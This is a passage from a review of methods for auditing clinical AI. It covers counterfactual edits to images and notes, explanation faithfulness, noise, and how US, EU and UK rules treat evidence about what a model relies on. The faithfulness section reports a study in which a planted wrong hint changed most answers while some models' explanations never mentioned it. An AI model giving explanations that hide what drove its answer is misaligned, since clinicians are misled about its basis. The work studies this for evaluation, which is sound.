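Edited images must look real to a human reader, but that is not enough. Earlier experiments on foundation models found that a neural network can detect a blur only 8 pixels wide in a large X-ray, so it may also detect traces of a generator that no radiologist can see. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

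They also tested whether the edited image still showed the same patient, by measuring its distance from the original in the representations of three networks. For comparison, they used real follow-up X-rays of patients who had developed the same finding within two years. The edited images were closer to the originals than the real follow-up X-rays were in one network, but further away in another. The test therefore didn't settle whether the edits preserved the patient's anatomy as well as a real follow-up X-ray would.

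A more direct control is an edit that should change nothing. The auditor passes the original X-ray through the same generator with an instruction to keep it normal, then subtracts any resulting change in the model's scores from the change caused by adding a disease. The same-label swap serves the same purpose in the audit of vision-language models. This control removes the effect of traces the generator leaves whatever the edit, but not the effect of a finding it adds without being asked, such as an enlarged heart, so a radiologist still has to check the edited images for other findings.

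## Changing one fact in the clinical text

A clinical note is easier to edit than an X-ray, because an auditor can change a fact by retyping a few words. In a minimal edit, the auditor changes only as much text as the new fact requires. The auditor then compares the model's answers to the original and edited notes.

Some edits should change the model's advice, such as replacing a normal potassium result with a dangerously high one. Others should make no difference, such as changing the gender of a patient with a broken wrist.

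*MamaBench* (2026), a test of diagnosis in maternal and child health, defines "diagnostic fixation" as diagnosing the original case correctly and then repeating that diagnosis after an edit has made it wrong. The definition excludes cases the model first got wrong, because an unchanged wrong answer is hard to interpret. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) restricts its main analysis in the same way.

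### A flipped biomarker

Suppose a patient has HER2-positive breast cancer, which means the tumour cells carry unusually large amounts of a protein called HER2. A model reads her chart and recommends chemotherapy with trastuzumab and pertuzumab, two drugs that target this protein. The auditor changes "HER2-positive" to "HER2-negative" throughout the chart and runs the model again. The new advice should drop both drugs, though it may keep the chemotherapy.

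*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) uses this edit for breast and stomach cancers. A model scores 1 if it drops every HER2-targeted drug, 0.5 if it drops only some or merely hedges in its explanation, and 0 if its recommendations stay the same.

This edit changes "HER2-positive" and "HER2+" to negative, but the chart may still mention months of trastuzumab treatment, so a careful reader might take "negative" for a typing error. The scoring rule also requires the model to drop trastuzumab deruxtecan, even though doctors give it for some advanced breast cancers that have low levels of HER2 and officially count as HER2-negative.

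### The Causal Sensitivity Score

Turk wrote 12 edits of five kinds, and the rules for scoring them, before running any model. He applied the edits to 224 cases prepared for tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on cancer treatment. Another language model compared each pair of recommendations and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average of these scores over all edits.

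| Kind of edit | Edited cases | Lowest and highest score among six models |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a biomarker result | 129 | 0.33 to 0.52 |
| Add that an earlier treatment failed | 269 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| Delete a biomarker result | 80 | 0.23 to 0.41 |
| Add or delete an operation | 306 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Change the stage of the cancer | 5 | 0.30 to 1.00 |

Turk compared this sensitivity score with a rubric that mainly measures how many of the treatments chosen by expert oncologists appear in the model's recommendations. A model can do well on the rubric by always recommending the usual drugs for a type of cancer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tied on the rubric, but their sensitivity scores were 0.394 and 0.309.

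Most of that difference came from the scoring. GPT-5.4 judged the other five models, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged GPT-5.4 so that it wouldn't grade itself. Opus was the stricter judge. The last column shows the scores when Opus judged every model.

| Model | Rubric | Sensitivity, two judges | Sensitivity, one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 | 0.359 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
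| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 0.341 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 0.314 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.391 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.428 |

With a single judge, the gap between Sonnet and GPT-5.4 shrinks from 0.085 to 0.027. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini are a better example of models with similar rubric scores and different sensitivity. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.49, which could easily be chance with only six models (p = 0.36), although Turk describes the rankings as nearly opposite.

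He calls the low scores on surgery edits a "universal safety blind spot". The evidence for this is weak, because many of the edits made no medical sense. Three medical professionals reviewed 100 scored edits, and at least one of them flagged 29 of the 49 surgery edits as incoherent. Some of these added a curative operation to the chart of a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that sensibly ignored the operation scored 0. Scores stayed low on the 20 coherent edits, but that is a small sample. Deleting an operation can also make the chart inconsistent, since other notes may still describe the patient as "post-op".

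Turk repeated 100 surgery edits with the models working as agents that looked up one section of the chart at a time. Sonnet's score rose from 0.070 to 0.273. GPT-5.4's stayed at 0.050, although it looked up the surgical records about as often as the others. Turk suggests that GPT-5.4 finds the information but doesn't act on it. He may be right, but this test used the same faulty edits, and the stricter judge again scored GPT-5.4.

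### Anchoring on the chief complaint

Turk's models received the whole chart at once or could look up any part of it, but a triage nurse learns about a patient gradually. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models update their judgement as a conversation continues. They asked six models to rate patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index, which most US emergency departments use.

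The models first received the opening four utterances of a nurse-patient conversation, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming). They then received the rest in four equal parts and gave a new rating after each. Language models generated 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

The group measured agreement with the correct ratings by quadratic weighted kappa:

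κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)² O_ij / Σ(i − j)² E_ij

Here O_ij is the share of cases with correct rating i and model rating j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Rating a level 1 patient as 5 carries 16 times the penalty of rating the patient as 2. The table gives the results for the 425 generated conversations and for the original hospital records, which the models received in full.

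| Model | Hospital record | First four utterances | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |

More conversation didn't improve any model's ratings by more than chance, and it made the two Qwen models reliably worse. Turning on the models' reasoning modes mostly didn't help. In the four models whose probabilities were available, the average surprisal of the correct rating (the negative logarithm of its probability) rose by 0.74 to 1.82 over the conversation, which corresponds to dividing that probability by about two to six.

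The later utterances contained useful information. In a separate test on 50 of the generated conversations, three clinicians and the six models could choose when to commit to a rating. The clinicians tended to wait longer and reached a kappa of 0.887 to 0.943, while the best model reached 0.295. The models did better on the conversations that clinicians wrote, with a kappa of 0.481 to 0.629 by the end, so the style of the generated conversations may explain part of their difficulty.

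The claim that the models fail to integrate later evidence is therefore well supported, but support for the claim that they anchor on the chief complaint is more mixed. Deleting the opening four utterances lowered kappa by 0.03 to 0.21 at the first rating but by only 0.01 to 0.09 at the last, where the drop was within the margin of error for three models. Deleting later passages made almost no difference. The models could often work out the chief complaint from the rest of the conversation, so deleting the opening didn't fully remove it.

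Changing one fact late in the conversation would be a cleaner test. Under the rules in the study's prompts, an adult who would otherwise be level 3 moves up to level 2 if oxygen saturation is below 92%. An auditor could change an oxygen saturation reading late in the conversation from 97% to 88% and count how often the rating changes to level 2.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A model can also explain its answer in writing, but the explanation can be plausible, meaning that readers find it convincing, without being faithful to what determined the answer. As with attribution maps, testing faithfulness requires changing the input.

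*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports three such tests of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 medical exam questions.

**Removing stated reasons.** In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers replaced the quoted words in the question with "[REDACTED]", one quotation at a time, and asked again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer, which the researchers took as a sign that many stated reasons played no part in the decision.

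However, as with hiding part of an X-ray, the remaining evidence may be enough for the model to reach the same answer. The same fact can also remain elsewhere in the question. In the study's example about a baby with an immune disorder, the researchers removed "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned hospital stays for "his bacterial infections".

The group also found that removals corrected wrong answers more often (14% to 31% of the time) than they made correct ones wrong (5% to 11%). This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because the models had answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly, and a model may already be less certain of those answers. A better control would be to redact facts that the model had not cited and compare the effects.

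**Reordering the options.** The researchers put three worked examples before each question, all with B as the correct answer, to see whether the models would then favour B. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% to 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the position of the answer, but the position had little influence on the models' choices.

**Planting a hint.** Adding a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer had a much larger effect.

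| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

This is the study's clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations. The hint changed most of the answers, yet two models never mentioned it and gave medical reasons instead. Claude mentioned the hint more often, but it chose the hinted answer about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. A program searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it may have missed less direct mentions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to such word searches and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An explanation that leaves out the hint may be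 accurate about the other influences, but a doctor reading it wouldn't learn why the answer was wrong.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures omissions more directly, by comparing how much each fact in a question affects the answer with how often the explanation mentions it. One question concerned a 19-year-old with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but none of its explanations mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect. Over 30 questions, the correlation between a fact's effect and how often it was mentioned was 0.30 for this model and 0.50 for the older GPT-3.5, though with wide margins of error. The study sampled 50 answers to each question so that one unusual answer could not distort the result.

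*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that only 19.2% of the symptoms and 31.8% of the anatomical findings that clinical models cited affected the answer when researchers removed them. In the other cases, the remaining evidence may sometimes have been enough to support the same answer.

### Sensitivity and noise

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the note doesn't. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 unchanged cases. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was lowest for transfer to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9%). Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Some of the 10% to 12% of answers that changed after a redaction in Afolabi's study could therefore have changed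 by chance.

Subtracting the noise from the share of changed answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model recommends an opioid with probability p for the original note and q for the edited one. Two runs on the original note disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs on the edited note with probability 2q(1 − q). The probability that one run on each note disagrees is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

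so the edit adds only the square of its effect. If it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected disagreement is 0.50, compared with 0.49 from noise alone. An auditor could easily overlook an edit that gives one more patient in ten an opioid. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing the direction of the changes, by comparing how many patients gained the opioid after the edit with how many lost it.

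Harmless rewording can also change a model's answers, and repeating runs does not account for this. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing the patient's gender in 919 exam questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported that gender and tone affected models' triage advice. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the effect exceeded the model's random variation, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase that changed about as many words. The paraphrases may have altered the meaning slightly, which would make this test too strict.

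An auditor therefore needs both repeated runs and a paraphrase of similar size. Some studies now report at least the repeated runs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), for example, gives the noise level and the smallest effect it could have detected alongside its results.

Random variation between runs matters less when the edit has a specific expected result. After an edit to HER2 status, a model is unlikely to drop every HER2-targeted drug by chance, but it might drop one, so the auditor should still run the original chart several times.

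### Agreeing on the right answer beforehand

All these tests depend on knowing what the model should do after the edit. Turk fixed his scoring rules in advance so that he could not adjust them to suit the results, but no independent clinician had approved them. *MedEinst* (2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases in which a small edit changes the correct diagnosis. Four physicians checked 1,500 of these pairs and judged 96.1% valid on criteria that included plausibility, consistency and the correct diagnosis. They agreed well with one another (kappa = 0.79).

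Clinicians can also check edits that are supposed to be irrelevant. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the patient sound more emotional or uncertain. They collected 7,356 judgements from physicians on the original and edited cases, and no physician assessed two versions of the same case. On cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points after the edits and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13.0 points. Physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but selecting cases by their majority recommendation favours them in this comparison. The main analysis also didn't compare the edits with matched paraphrases, so the models' drops may partly reflect a general sensitivity to wording.

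Physicians may also disagree about the right response to an edited case, or decide that the chart no longer makes sense. Auditors can exclude such cases or accept more than one answer, as long as they choose the rule before running the model. Turk plans to give half credit when a model leaves its advice unchanged and explains that the edited chart is contradictory.

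## What regulators ask developers to show

Researchers devised the tests described so far, and a developer can sell a clinical AI product without running most of them. Regulators mostly ask for evidence of how well the product performs, both overall and in particular groups of patients, and of what the developer tells users. They less often ask for evidence that the output depends on the right information. Regulators know about shortcuts, but they usually address them through the choice of test patients rather than by testing what information the model uses.

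### The US draft on AI devices

In the United States, many devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New types of device and high-risk devices go through other reviews. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2025, describes what developers should submit for AI products under all of these routes.

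The FDA still labels the document "Draft" and "Not for implementation". Finalising it was a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that it has since moved up the list. The final version will still contain recommendations, which developers need not follow if they meet the law in another way.

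In the draft, the FDA describes the shortcut problem accurately. Its examples include melanoma photographs that contain a ruler and training sets in which one machine took all the images of diseased patients. A model may learn such cues and make "seemingly accurate (but misleading) predictions based on irrelevant characteristics". The agency adds that these correlations are particularly hard to find when the validation data contain the same confounders.

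Its main remedy is better test data, which developers should keep away from the people building the model and generally take from different hospitals than the training data. The FDA suggests three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, likewise told MedTech Dive that developers should validate models in the population they are meant for.

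Developers should also report performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital and equipment, along with "other relevant confounding factors". Those factors could include a chest drain, but only if the developer has thought of drains and labelled them. The study needs enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically conclusive result only if the developer makes a specific claim about that subgroup.

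A model that relies on a shortcut could pass regulatory review. Suppose the developer must show that the model's sensitivity for pneumothorax is above 80% in a study that includes 200 patients with the disease.

| Patients with a pneumothorax | Number | Detected | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 160 | 152 | 95% | 90% to 97% |
| Without a drain | 40 | 24 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
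| All | 200 | 176 | 88% | 83% to 92% |

The draft allows developers to compare the lower end of the confidence interval with a goal they set in advance. Here the lower end is 83%, so the model passes, even though it misses 40% of untreated patients. Grouping patients by whether they have a drain would reveal this problem, which might not show up in results grouped by age, sex and hospital.

Some of the draft's other recommendations come closer to asking what a model's output is based on. The FDA asks for "a description of features" and enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model. For a neural network, that description could be complete without identifying which signs of disease the features represent, as with the 1,024 unlabelled numbers in DenseNet-121.

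The FDA also says developers should test robustness to foreseeable changes in the input, where the risk justifies it. It notes that image classifiers may be sensitive to rotation, brightness or random noise. Changing an image's brightness and rerunning the model is a counterfactual test of whether the output depends on a clinically irrelevant property. The same procedure could test whether the output depends on a drain or a hospital marker, but the FDA discusses rotation, brightness and noise in terms of precision, meaning whether repeated measurements agree.

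For devices that resemble questionnaires and measure poorly defined properties of a patient, the agency says developers may need to show construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An auditor asks nearly the same question about a pneumothorax detector that might be detecting chest drains instead, but the draft raises it only for questionnaire-like devices. In the draft, "masking" means hiding the correct diagnosis from the people using the device in a study, not hiding part of an image.

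The FDA is more demanding about cases that a model does not process. Suppose a quality check rejects images from 20 of 100 sick patients, and the model detects the disease in 76 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 95%, or 76% if the rejected images count as misses. The agency recommends reporting this worst case because the rejected images may be the difficult ones.

### Information for users and the public

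For many imaging products, the main evidence is a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. This follows from a principle the FDA cites about measuring "the performance of the Human-AI Team". A reader study doesn't identify shortcuts, and it can show that a model helps doctors even if the model relies on one, for instance because the doctors notice and correct the errors the shortcut causes.

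The draft doesn't require developers to provide heat maps or other explanations. If they do, the FDA wants them to test the explanations with the intended users, because a badly designed one could "significantly mislead users". The agency also accepts that it may not be feasible to explain a deep neural network well enough for users to fully understand its recommendations. A warning label may not control the risk if a device performs poorly in some of its intended patients.

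The public sees less than the reviewers do. For each authorised device there is normally a public summary, and the FDA recommends that it include:

- a statement that the device contains AI, and how it uses AI
- the class of model, such as a transformer, and its limitations
- the size, source and demographic make-up of the training and validation data
- how the developer kept the two sets of data independent
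- the statistical uncertainty of the predictions
- any plans for updating the model.

This list doesn't include tests of what the model uses. A developer could report one in a model card, an optional standard summary whose suggested contents include "known biases or failure modes". Developers leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the public summary, so if it doesn't mention a masking or counterfactual test, a hospital would have to ask the developer whether it ran one.

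### When a clinician can review the basis

US law does contain the word "basis", in the rules that decide whether software for clinicians is a medical device in the first place. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance issued on 29 January, explains four criteria. Software that meets all four falls outside device regulation:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
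2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations.

An X-ray classifier fails the first criterion, so it remains a device no matter how well its output is explained. The fourth criterion matters more for language models that work with notes. The FDA recommends that a developer meet it by telling clinicians in plain language what information goes into the software, how the developer built and validated it, what data it relies on, and what information about the current patient is missing or unusual. The developer may sometimes need to test whether users understand this information.

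"Basis" here means material that a clinician can check, which may differ from the information that determined the output. One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP. Suppose a model receives all four but its prediction barely changes with the BNP result. The label would correctly list BNP as an input, and a doctor might trust the prediction more after seeing it listed. Changing only the BNP value and running the model again would show how little the result affects the prediction, but the guidance doesn't call for this test.

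The agency does say that clinicians benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. This is straightforward to explain for a program that matches a patient's records to a treatment guideline. For a language model, the obvious substitute is the model's written explanation, but the experiments with planted hints showed that it may leave out whatever changed the answer.

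The FDA considers urgent decisions incompatible with the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined which decisions count as time-critical. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, so a triage chatbot for the public would normally count as one, although the agency chooses not to enforce device requirements for some software.

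### Planned changes and generative models

A developer that may want to retrain a model after it goes on sale can submit a plan for future changes with the original application, under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The FDA first issued this guidance in final form in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan describes the modifications and how the developer will assess them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

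The value of such a plan depends on what it measures. A plan that compared only AUROC would have allowed the further training that made the scores of Sharma's retinal model correlate more strongly with age. Adding a limit on that correlation would have caught the change, and checking it requires only the model's scores and the patients' ages.

Rules for generative models are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that contain generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper sets no expectations about evidence, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. The FDA received more than 500 comments, which RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes in *GenAI* as offering a wide variety of advice. The priorities that Taylor reported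 also include drafting guidance on generative AI.

### The European Union

European developers must satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, and the AI Act of 2024 adds further duties. The device regulation requires software to deliver "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use", backed by a clinical evaluation. Most diagnostic software also needs approval from an independent assessor called a notified body. The AI Act, as adopted, classifies AI in any device that needs this approval as high-risk, and the notified body checks the requirements of both laws in one procedure.

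Three articles of the Act are most relevant here. Article 13, on transparency, requires that users be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The system's instructions must cover its performance for specific groups of people, when appropriate, and any technical means of explaining its output, where applicable. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, with attention to people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity".

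The Act comes closest to requiring developers to show what a model uses in its annex on technical documentation. Developers must describe the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". A strict assessor could cite this to request ablation or counterfactual results, but the annex doesn't specify a test, so a developer could also respond with a paragraph about the design.

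The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, including the AI's role in them. This right applies to a separate list of uses, which includes emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. Each explanation covers a decision about one person, so it wouldn't reveal a shortcut that slightly affects many patients.

Developers can't safely rely on the 2024 text of the Act to know their duties or when they apply. That text set application dates of 2 August 2026 for the separate list and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A month later, it proposed changing the Act so that its high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

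### The United Kingdom and the shared principles

Britain regulates medical software mainly under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which require a device to be safe and to perform as its manufacturer intends. They include no specific requirement about what information an AI model uses. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that the British regulator, the MHRA, and the FDA are each still working on a framework better suited to generative AI.

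The two agencies and Health Canada published ten non-binding principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. They cover representative data, separate training and test sets, testing under clinical conditions, and the performance of the human and the AI together. The principle on information for users includes "the basis for decision-making when available", so a developer who has no such information doesn't have to produce it.

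| Rule or principles | Performance overall | Performance by subgroup | Explanation to the user | Evidence about the basis of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through robustness tests and, for some devices, construct validity |
| FDA decision support guidance | A description of validation results | A description of untested or variable groups | Yes | A description, not a test |
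| FDA guidance on planned changes | Yes, for the changed model | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan |
| EU AI Act | Yes | When appropriate | Yes | A description, not a test |
| UK device regulations | Yes | Not specifically | Instructions for use | No |
| Good machine learning practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | When available |

### Are good outcomes enough?

Some scholars think regulators are right to concentrate on performance. Babic and colleagues, who warned against requiring after-the-fact explanations, want regulators to focus on whether a system is safe and effective when people use it, and to put more emphasis on clinical trials. The philosopher Alex John London argued more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that careful evidence of accuracy can justify using a model that nobody can explain, just as doctors have long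 prescribed drugs that worked for reasons nobody understood.

There are practical reasons for this view too. Sensitivity has an agreed definition, while no regulator has set a pass mark for a masking or ablation test. A rule about the basis of an output might also penalise a model for using a real sign of disease that doctors haven't recognised yet.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee take the opposite view. From their work on COVID-19 detectors, they concluded that testing at outside hospitals is not sufficient and that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their argument concerns what developers and auditors should find out before any patient is involved, and it doesn't depend on doctors understanding each diagnosis.

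The comparison with drugs is limited because a model's performance, unlike a drug's chemistry, may change when a hospital buys a new scanner. The FDA warns that performance can change with the patients, the equipment or the way staff use the device. Continuous monitoring would strengthen the case for relying on outcomes, but the agency generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices reviewed through the 510(k) route.

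Much of the disagreement is about which patients the outcome study includes. In the hypothetical pneumothorax study, an outcome test would have been enough if the developer had recruited more untreated patients and set a separate goal for them. But someone would first have had to suspect that the model relied on the drain, and testing what the model uses is one way to find reason to suspect it. A regulator could therefore keep outcomes as the standard for approval and still ask developers which shortcuts they looked for and how. The draft already allows this, since the FDA encourages developers to discuss new validation methods with it before they apply.

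## Combining the tests into a validation plan

A developer that tells a regulator it looked for shortcuts also has to explain how, because different tests support different kinds of conclusions. The table compares attribution maps, ablation (including erasure) and counterfactual changes to the input.

| | Attribution map | Ablation or erasure | Counterfactual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The weights for gradient maps; outputs alone for maps made by covering patches | The weights | Outputs alone |
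| A positive result establishes | A place to investigate | The output depends on whatever the auditor removed, which may include more than the cue | The output depends on something the edit changed |
| A null result establishes | Very little | The model can do without that component or direction, though others may carry the same information | The cue doesn't decide these cases, if the edit worked |
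| Common false alarms | Conspicuous objects that the model ignores | Loss of disease signal along with the cue | Unrequested changes and traces of editing |
| Clinical labels required | None to draw the map; outlines to score it | The cue and the diagnosis | The expected answer, and a check of each edit |
| Pass mark fixed beforehand? | Rarely | With difficulty | Yes, as a maximum or minimum number of changed answers |

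A counterfactual test counts changed answers, and a clinician can decide beforehand how many would be acceptable. Ablation usually produces a loss of accuracy, which has no obvious acceptable limit. *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification Through Counterfactual Analysis* (Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) removed information about the scanning site from the second-to-last layer of a network that detects Parkinson's disease in MRI scans. The network's AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing information about sex changed it by only 0.004. The network clearly depends on something tied to the site, but it would have been hard to decide in advance whether a loss of 0.02 should count as a failure. Some of the loss may also come from removing disease signal that differs between the nine sites.

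*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study from outside medicine, proposes that a map should beat the best trivial control under more than one kind of image alteration. No map passed on a detector that classified 96 of 100 edited frames as real, but most of the same maps passed on another detector. Whether a map passes therefore depends heavily on the model under test.

Counterfactual tests can also hide a problem if the auditor reports only an average. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) describes using an image editor to erase labels and side markers from chest X-rays. A foundation model's AUROC was 0.965 before the edits and 0.967 after. This small difference is reassuring, but AUROC can stay the same while some patients' scores rise and others fall, so the auditor should also count how many patients' answers changed.

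### Testing the tests on planted shortcuts

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model uses, so researchers plant a shortcut and check which methods find it. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package with 20 detection methods, including probes, clustering, fairness measures and attribution maps, and benchmarks the 13 that need only a model's representations and the patients' labels.

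The planted test used random representations in which a few of the numbers were shifted up for one group of patients and down for another, with the shift measured in standard deviations. The detectors were also run on seven networks' representations of real chest X-rays from CheXpert. The table shows how the more responsive detectors behaved.

| Detector | No shift | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.8 | Sex, CheXpert | Race, CheXpert |
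|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | No alarm | Missed | Found | 6 of 7 networks | 0 of 7 |
| Clustering | No alarm | Missed | Found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Frequency analysis | False alarms with 512 numbers | Missed | Found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Statistical test of each number | False alarm in 40% of runs | Found | Found | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Geometric comparison of the groups | False alarms with 256 or more numbers | Found | Found | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
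| Bias direction, input subsets, demographic parity | Always a false alarm | Always an alarm | Always an alarm | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Four other detectors never responded to the planted shift. Cajas and colleagues recommend relying on agreement between detectors. A rule that required seven of the 12 to agree gave no false alarms but missed the smallest shift. Because three detectors always raise an alarm and four never do, the rule in effect requires four of the remaining five to agree.

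The statistical and geometric methods detected the smallest planted shift but flagged nothing in the chest X-rays. The planted shift changed a few numbers, while a trained network may spread information about sex or race across many. A benchmark with planted shortcuts therefore shows which detector is best for that type of shortcut, but the ranking may not hold for a real model.

The raw counts also overstate how much the detectors agree on real data. For race in MIMIC-CXR, five of the 13 detectors flagged RAD-DINO, but three of those always raise an alarm. A fourth, frequency analysis, gave false alarms on representations of 512 numbers, and RAD-DINO's have 768. The benchmark gives much reason to trust only the fifth flag, from clustering.

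Cajas and colleagues suggest that probes missed race because networks encode it less linearly than sex. The cut-off for raising an alarm may explain more of the failure, since Glocker's group recovered race from CheXpert images with an AUROC of about 0.78 using a linear test on a frozen backbone. The package's developers say that its alarms indicate encoding but don't prove that a model relies on the attribute. The package is best used at the start of an audit, to choose which attributes to test by intervention.

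Other planted benchmarks test the later stages. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with hospital tags, false alarms were worst on photographs of dogs. On those photographs, gradient maps resembled a map of the tag slightly more for the network that didn't use the tag (0.76) than for the one that did (0.71). The concept-based method didn't raise this kind of false alarm.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that looks for unlabelled subgroups by clustering. They added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to CheXpert images, both correlated with an enlarged heart. The clusters separated all four combinations of tag and lines. An analysis based on only one of the two artefacts missed the much larger gaps that the other caused. The artefacts were deliberately strong, so this was a fairly easy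 test.

On unaltered X-rays, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups the method found. Some of this spread arises because the method uses the model's own predictions to form the groups. The worst group consisted almost entirely of X-rays the model had called positive, which guarantees high sensitivity (0.98) and very low specificity (0.02). Another low-accuracy group included many X-rays showing pacemakers, which is a more useful finding to investigate.

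Auditors also need to know whether a model's performance on generated images predicts its performance on real ones. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, nine on images from each of two makes of X-ray machine. They tested each classifier on real X-rays from the other make, and on X-rays from its own make that a generator had converted to the other make's style. The correlation between the real and simulated changes in performance was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple alteration, which was sharpening.

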